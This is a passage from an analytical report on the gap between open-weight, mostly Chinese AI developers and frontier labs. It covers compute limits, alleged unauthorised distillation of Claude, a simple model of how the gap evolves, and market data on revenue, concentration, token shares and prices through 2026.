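Smaller open models are also getting closer to some of the models that leaders sell. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. On Toolathlon-Verified, a test of using software tools, it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and came close to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Three of the four open-weight models in the same comparison use 40 to 55 billion active parameters, so they need about twice as much arithmetic for each token. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both have better models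 than these, and K2-Horizon did less well at browsing the web.

Cheaper computation helps only developers who can get the chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves 7 points in six months. A follower whose releases each matched the same leading model as before would therefore be twice as far behind by its next release.

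Smaller developers can make up for some of their disadvantage by using AI models to help with research. Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on speeding up GPU code late in development. Leading developers use their models the same way, so this does not necessarily narrow the gap, but it lets a small team get more from limited hardware.

### Distillation without permission

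Leading developers usually forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude on a large scale. Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fake accounts, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Aigazine attributes about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with all three.

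If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them would total 32 billion tokens. Nesov's revised estimate is that an Opus 4 model was trained on 27 trillion tokens, more than 800 times as many. Distillation on this scale could not replace pretraining, but it could be very valuable in post-training, which needs far fewer examples. It would also be cheap, costing about $480,000 at $15 per million tokens, the price of K3's output.

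In July the US government accused Moonshot of secretly distilling an Anthropic model to develop K3. It is unclear how much of K3's ability came from Claude. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. This is plausible because the public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so a developer that copied their answers would collect few good examples of hacking. But Moonshot may have just put less effort into hacking, and K3's weakness there is poor evidence of how it became good at other tasks.

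By autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their defences against distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these measures, together with new American rules on the use of data centres abroad, were delaying releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Both restrictions took effect around the same time, so it is unclear from the delays how much Z.ai depended on distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months. That would be a setback after K3, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was about that far behind in April.

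If only some leading developers restrict distillation, the copying may just shift to other developers' models. According to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, many Chinese developers switched to Google's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to use. A student model can learn from any teacher that is better than it at something, so one leader with weak defences may be enough to keep this route open. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation also weakens chip controls, because it lets a developer acquire abilities that would otherwise take more computing power.

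### If the leader stops or restricts access

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the current lag does not reveal what would happen if American developers slowed down. For that, one would have to separate the capabilities that Chinese developers build with their own talent, data and chips from those they get from the United States. The latter include distillation, smuggled chips and help from American models. The authors consider distillation especially important because its influence may be large and leaders can do something about it.

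A simple calculation illustrates how much the answer depends on this division. Let g be the gap in points on Epoch AI's index. The leader improves by r points a year, and the follower improves by h points through its own work. Distillation adds more when the gap is larger, because there is more to learn, and adds nothing once the gap is zero. The gap then changes each year at the rate

r − h − kg

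where k measures how effective distillation is. Suppose that the gap is now steady at 5 points, about the distance between K3 and Fable 5, while the leader improves by 14 points a year. A follower with 9 points a year of its own progress must then be getting the other 5 from distillation, and one with 2 points of its own must be getting 12. The two followers look identical today, but a change by the leader would affect them very differently.

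| What changes | Follower with 9 points a year of its own | Follower with 2 points a year of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stops improving, distillation continues | Level after 5 months | Level after 10 months |
| Leader stops improving, distillation ends | Level after 7 months | Level after 2.5 years |
| Leader improves only through post-training, distillation continues | Level after 15 months | Gap settles at 2 points |
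| Leader improves only through post-training, distillation ends | Level after 2.4 years | Gap grows by 5 points a year |
| Leader continues as before, distillation ends | Gap grows by 5 points a year | Gap grows by 12 points a year |

The third and fourth rows come closest to a scenario in which models stop getting larger. In both, the leader still gains 6.9 points a year, the rate Ivanov measured among open-weight models of equal loss. A follower with strong research of its own would slowly catch up, even without access to the leader's models. One that relied mainly on copying would never quite catch up, because the leader's models would keep improving and copying would help less as the gap narrowed.

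These rates would not stay constant in practice. Moonshot's new architecture and DeepSeek's rapid improvements suggest that the best Chinese developers do much original work, but the delays in November suggest that they also depend on American models or chips. These developers probably fall somewhere between the two columns.

If every American company blocked access to its models, weaker developers would still have what they have already learned, and they could train on other models. Anyone can download K3 and train another model on its answers without Anthropic's or OpenAI's permission. That could help weaker developers reach K3's level, but to go further they would need their own research or a better open model.

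## What has happened to prices, use and revenue

The best open-weight models are now only months behind the frontier. Customers have begun to divide their use among more developers, but most of their spending still goes to Anthropic and OpenAI. If similar capability led to a more equal market, that spending should by now be divided among more developers too. Market data rarely include training compute, so scale here means total parameters.

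### Revenue at leaders and followers

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti*, Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish-language report on the company's stock market filing. OpenAI's quarterly revenue was about $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

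Two of the followers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), are listed and publish accounts. 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026) compares their results for the first half of the year. 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* adds later figures for both and for DeepSeek, and *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) gives a figure for Moonshot. The table converts yuan at about 6.7 to the dollar.

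| Developer | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Latest pace, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.3 billion | $68 billion (third quarter) |
| OpenAI | – | $40 billion (third quarter) |
| Z.ai | $142 million | $1.6 billion (August) |
| MiniMax | $117 million | Over $800 million (August) |
| Moonshot AI | – | $300 million (June) |
| DeepSeek | – | $120 million (January to July) |

In the first half of the year, Anthropic earned about 115 times as much as Z.ai. At the latest pace it earns about 42 times as much, so Z.ai is growing faster, though from a much smaller base. The August figures need some caution. According to LatePost, "ARR", the measure Z.ai and MiniMax use, can mean either recurring revenue or all recent revenue scaled up to a year, and the companies have not made clear which. Z.ai's figure implies about $133 million a month, nearly as much as it earned in the whole first half.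 Moonshot's figure predates the launch of Kimi K3, and the company's president said revenue from business customers rose several-fold afterwards.

The two leaders also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales through partners such as cloud companies. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that counting OpenAI's sales the same way had raised its annualized revenue from about $50 billion to $70 billion. Counted the same way, the two companies' revenues may therefore be much closer than the table suggests.

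### Losses and exits

Z.ai and MiniMax both lose far more than they earn. Their adjusted losses for the half-year, which exclude some accounting items, were about $292 million and $293 million. 虎嗅网's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026) gives their gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, as 26.4 per cent and 17.9 per cent. Z.ai's margin had been 50 per cent a year earlier, before the company moved from installing models on customers' own machines to selling access through the cloud.

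These figures allow a rough estimate of how much each company would have to sell to break even. If margins and all other costs stayed the same, the revenue needed would be

current revenue + loss / gross margin

For Z.ai this comes to about $1.25 billion per half-year, or $2.5 billion a year, compared with its August pace of $1.6 billion a year. MiniMax would need about $3.5 billion a year and is at just over $0.8 billion. Z.ai could reach its figure with a few more months of rapid growth, but only if its next model cost no more than the last one and competition did not reduce its margin further.

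钛媒体, in *智谱和MiniMax，进入“低价增长”时代*, reports that DeepSeek lowered its prices again on 10 September, when it released V4.1 Flash, and expects this to hold back growth at Zhipu and MiniMax. Leading developers also compete on low-priced models. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent since its launch, making it cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

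Investors have so far covered the followers' losses. Moonshot was valued at about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025. By the time it filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong, it was seeking funding at a $50 billion valuation, LatePost reports. Investor funding lets more developers stay in the market than sales alone would support, so their survival is weak evidence that they can compete on equal terms.

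Some developers have given up competing. In January 2025, Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, said the company would stop training very large models. Mertens and colleagues had found 01.AI unusually good at getting performance from its compute, but evidently this was not enough. Its decision, like the 2024 deals involving Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai, came after the parameter counts of the best models had fallen. A pause in parameter growth therefore did not by itself make competing affordable. Training compute and the costs of research and staff were still rising.

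### The effective number of firms

Using the annual pace in the revenue table, Anthropic has 61.3 per cent of the six developers' combined revenue, OpenAI 36.1 per cent, Z.ai 1.4 per cent, MiniMax 0.7 per cent, Moonshot 0.3 per cent and DeepSeek 0.1 per cent. The effective number of firms is therefore

1 / (0.613² + 0.361² + 0.014² + 0.007² + 0.003² + 0.001²) ≈ 2.0

The two leaders alone would give 1.9, so the four followers add almost nothing to the number. If the followers' revenue grew tenfold and the leaders' stayed the same, the number would be only 2.8. Raising OpenAI's revenue by 40 per cent, to count partner sales as Anthropic does, gives 2.1.

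The calculation leaves out Google, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and ByteDance, which sell AI as part of much larger businesses, as well as private companies such as Mistral and Cohere. Including Google in particular would raise the number. The figures also cover different months and combine consumer subscriptions with sales to businesses.

The trend is easier to see in a narrower market. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates how businesses divide their spending on APIs, the interfaces through which their software calls a model.

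| Developer | Share of spending, 2025 | Share of spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |

The effective number of firms in 2025 was between 3.4 and 3.6, depending on how many companies made up the last row. It fell to between 2.4 and 2.5 in 2026. On these figures, the market became much more concentrated in the same year that open-weight models came closer to the frontier.

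Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in this result. But data from Vercel, whose AI Gateway passes requests from applications to many developers' models, support the result's main point. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) finds that Anthropic has received more than 60 per cent of spending on the gateway in every month measured.

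### Why shares of tokens, customers and revenue differ

The same gateway looks far more competitive when measured by tokens. In July 2026 Anthropic processed 29.8 per cent of the tokens, DeepSeek about 25 per cent, OpenAI 12.8 per cent and Google 10.7 per cent. None of the other developers had a larger share than Google, so the effective number of firms was between 5.0 and 5.6. But Anthropic received 65.1 per cent of the same customers' spending that month, which puts the effective number of firms between about 2.0 and 2.4.

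Estimates of how widely businesses use open-weight models vary for the same reason. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports Vercel's figures for August, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) gives the share of its enterprise customers that used at least one such model. Roytburg's figure also counts closed Chinese models and comes from Ramp, a platform that American companies use to manage their spending.

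| What is counted | Source | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses on Ramp | Roytburg, September 2026 | 3.6% |
| Enterprise customers on Vercel's gateway | Constellation Research, June 2026 | About 12% |
| Use by businesses | Menlo Ventures, 2026 | 19% |
| Spending by businesses | Menlo Ventures, 2026 | 4% |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway | Vaughan-Nichols, August 2026 | 56% |
| Spending on Vercel's gateway | Vaughan-Nichols, August 2026 | 14% |

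A developer's share of tokens can differ from its share of spending because prices differ. Vaughan-Nichols calculates from Vercel's August figures that a token from a closed model cost about 7.8 times as much as one from an open-weight model. The amount of work done per token also varies. Vercel found that Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as K2.5, because customers gave it long tasks to carry out as an agent. A developer can therefore gain a large share of tokens without taking over much of its rivals' work.

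Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Cloutier and colleagues note that this is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. If Fireworks earned 10 cents per million tokens, a price chosen only for illustration, it would earn $4 million a day. Anthropic earned about $184 million a day in the third quarter.

Customer counts don't show how unequally customers spend. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 44.8 per cent of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI. One per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of the two developers' revenue on Ramp. The median company in that top 1 per cent spends $10,200 per employee per month, while the median company overall spends $16.32. A follower could therefore win most ordinary companies as customers and still earn only a small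 share of the market's revenue.

Customers also do not seem to be tied to one supplier. In the Ramp figures, only 56.8 per cent of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 per cent, or half of those paying, must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Businesses can add a new supplier without dropping an old one. The share paying SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent in a month. Kharazian expects it to join the two leaders in a three-way race, partly because of its "immense compute advantage". If so, the addition of another very large company would make the market less concentrated, and smaller developers would face more competition.

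### How fast prices have fallen

The price businesses pay per token has fallen more slowly than the price of a fixed level of capability, which *The Price of Progress* found fell five- to tenfold a year. Roytburg reports that the average price on Ramp fell from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, a rate of a little under threefold a year. One likely reason is that many customers spend their savings on better models instead of buying last year's quality for less.

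An average price can also fall without any developer lowering its prices, if customers switch to cheaper models. On Vercel's gateway it fell by 13.6 per cent in July, but it would have stayed almost the same if customers had kept June's mix of models. Most of OpenAI's new volume, for instance, went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a further fall of 23.2 per cent in August, when open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 36 to 56 per cent. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the decline there to both price cuts and customers switching to cheaper models.

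This makes it difficult to estimate how strongly demand responds to price. In July, volume on Vercel's gateway grew by 59 per cent and spending by 37 per cent while the average price fell. Customers' own choices caused that fall, so the figures don't show that lower prices brought in much more business. An economist would need a price change unrelated to demand, and would have to follow the same customers before and after it.

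A three-week interruption in the supply of Anthropic's Fable 5 comes closer to such a test. Export controls kept the model off the gateway until 1 July. Its daily volume then returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had never used it before. Many of the earlier users had apparently found a good enough alternative, while other teams were keen to pay for the best model available. Switching models on the gateway takes one line of code, so this does not show how easily a bank or hospital could leave its supplier.

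### Whether the newest models still command a premium

Customers still pay much more for some models than for others. In July, Anthropic's average price per token on Vercel's gateway was 4.4 times that of all other developers combined, up from 3.4 times in June. Part of the gap exists because Anthropic sells nothing as cheap as GPT-5-Nano or DeepSeek's V4 Flash. But customers could have chosen those models, and often did. Even for programming, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, though Anthropic still received more than 80 per cent of the spending.

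The premium for any one model may not last long. Roytburg reports that average prices for Anthropic and OpenAI models on Ramp rose when the companies launched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then gradually fell as customers turned to good mid-priced models. Anthropic has charged nearly twice as much as OpenAI all year, but Kharazian thinks its advantage is shrinking as OpenAI gains volume through lower prices.

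Frontier models' share of use on Ramp fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent in September. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* described a similar loss of interest that autumn. But in October the most expensive models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5 per cent of spending on Ramp, slightly more than the month before.

Customers are quickly adopting cheap new models, such as DeepSeek's, but passing over the most expensive new ones. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports that most traffic on Vercel's gateway runs on models less than two months old, and puts a model's half-life at six weeks.

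Such rapid turnover makes frequent releases valuable. If a model's traffic halves every six weeks, it averages about 32 per cent of its starting level over six months and about 17 per cent over a year. A developer that switched from releasing a model every six months to every twelve would therefore lose nearly half of its average traffic, even if each new model were as popular as the last. Moonshot expects to make that switch if it loses access to computing power abroad.

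Selland (2026) asks in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* whether leaders now offer more performance than most customers need, which the business scholar Clayton Christensen saw as the point where cheaper rivals begin to take over. On OpenRouter, about 80 per cent of volume goes to models priced below $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3 per cent to those priced at $5 or more. This split suggests overshooting, but the expensive models have a larger share of revenue than of volume. If the cheap models charged 30 cents on average and the expensive ones $5, the 3.3 per cent would bring in about two thirds as much input revenue as the 80 per cent.

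The followers that came closest to the frontier have also begun to charge more. Open-weight developers' share of spending on Vercel's gateway stayed below 4 per cent from April to June 2026, even as their share of tokens nearly tripled. Their share of spending then rose to 8.6 per cent in July. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90 per cent of the growth with their models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. This is the best evidence in the market data that catching up in capability brings revenue. However, the gain came mainly at Google's expense, and Anthropic kept its share.

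### Who gains when models become cheap and alike

Users gain first, since they can buy the same work for less or better work for the same price. How much they gain depends on competition among the companies that sell applications. Suppose an application costs $20 a month and its maker spends $8 of that on tokens. If token prices halve, the maker saves $4 per customer. It has to pass that saving on only if customers can easily find a similar application.

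Application makers have grown, but the leading developers have grown faster by selling applications themselves. Menlo Ventures estimates that revenue from the leading developers' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. Established software companies lead in some other fields, with 91 per cent of the market in IT and 88 per cent in data science. Cheap models help these companies most, because they already have customers and can change model suppliers without those customers noticing.

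Menlo Ventures estimates that the leading developers receive 69 per cent of businesses' spending on AI across all uses, up from 50 per cent in 2025. The market grew from $33 billion to $177 billion over the same period, so their share would now be worth about $122 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in revenue at a rate of about $108 billion a year in the third quarter, including revenue from consumers, so the estimate looks high unless Google or other large developers make up the difference. Even if the total is too high, the leaders have not yet lost their profits to application makers in the way one would expect if models had become interchangeable.

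Cloud companies can profit whichever model customers choose. 第一财经's *智谱跌超3%* (2026) links to a report that Amazon's cloud service now offers GLM-5.3 and pays Z.ai a share of the revenue based on use. This saves Z.ai the cost of building a sales network abroad, but Amazon keeps part of what customers pay and deals with them directly.

Suppliers of computing power gain as long as the volume of work grows faster than the cost per token falls. Unlike an extra copy of ordinary software, which costs almost nothing, every token uses chips and electricity. After launching K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions to save computing power for existing subscribers. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Suppliers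 could evidently charge even a leading developer high prices. Their position could weaken if prices for AI keep falling. Roytburg reports Morgan Stanley's warning that up to $300 billion in bonds, issued to build data centres that did not yet have tenants, could be at risk.

### Why the figures do not isolate the effect of similar scale

Leading developers are still enlarging their models, so these data do not cover the situation described in the original claim. Followers' models also improved for several reasons, including better algorithms and distillation. Over the same months, agents became the main users of tokens, and new rules restricted access to chips and models. Any of these could have changed market shares even if no developer's relative scale changed.

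Moonshot's share of spending on Vercel's gateway quadrupled in the month Kimi K3 appeared. K3 may be nearly as large as Anthropic's Opus 4 models, but it was also much better at agent work than Moonshot's earlier models. Z.ai's results suggest that this improvement mattered more than size. Its GLM-5.2 is much smaller than DeepSeek V4 Pro, yet Z.ai's share of spending grew while DeepSeek's barely moved. This comparison is imperfect because much of DeepSeek's traffic went to its smaller V4 Flash.

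Google's decline supports the same conclusion. It has its own chips, huge data centres and a long record of training frontier models, so a lack of scale can hardly explain why its share of businesses' API spending fell from 21 to 9 per cent in a year. On Vercel's gateway, its share of tokens fell from nearly 40 per cent in April to 11 per cent in July. Customers may have found its models worse for programming, or too expensive for routine work once DeepSeek offered a cheaper choice. Google lost share to both a more expensive rival and a much smaller one, despite having resources comparable to the leaders'.
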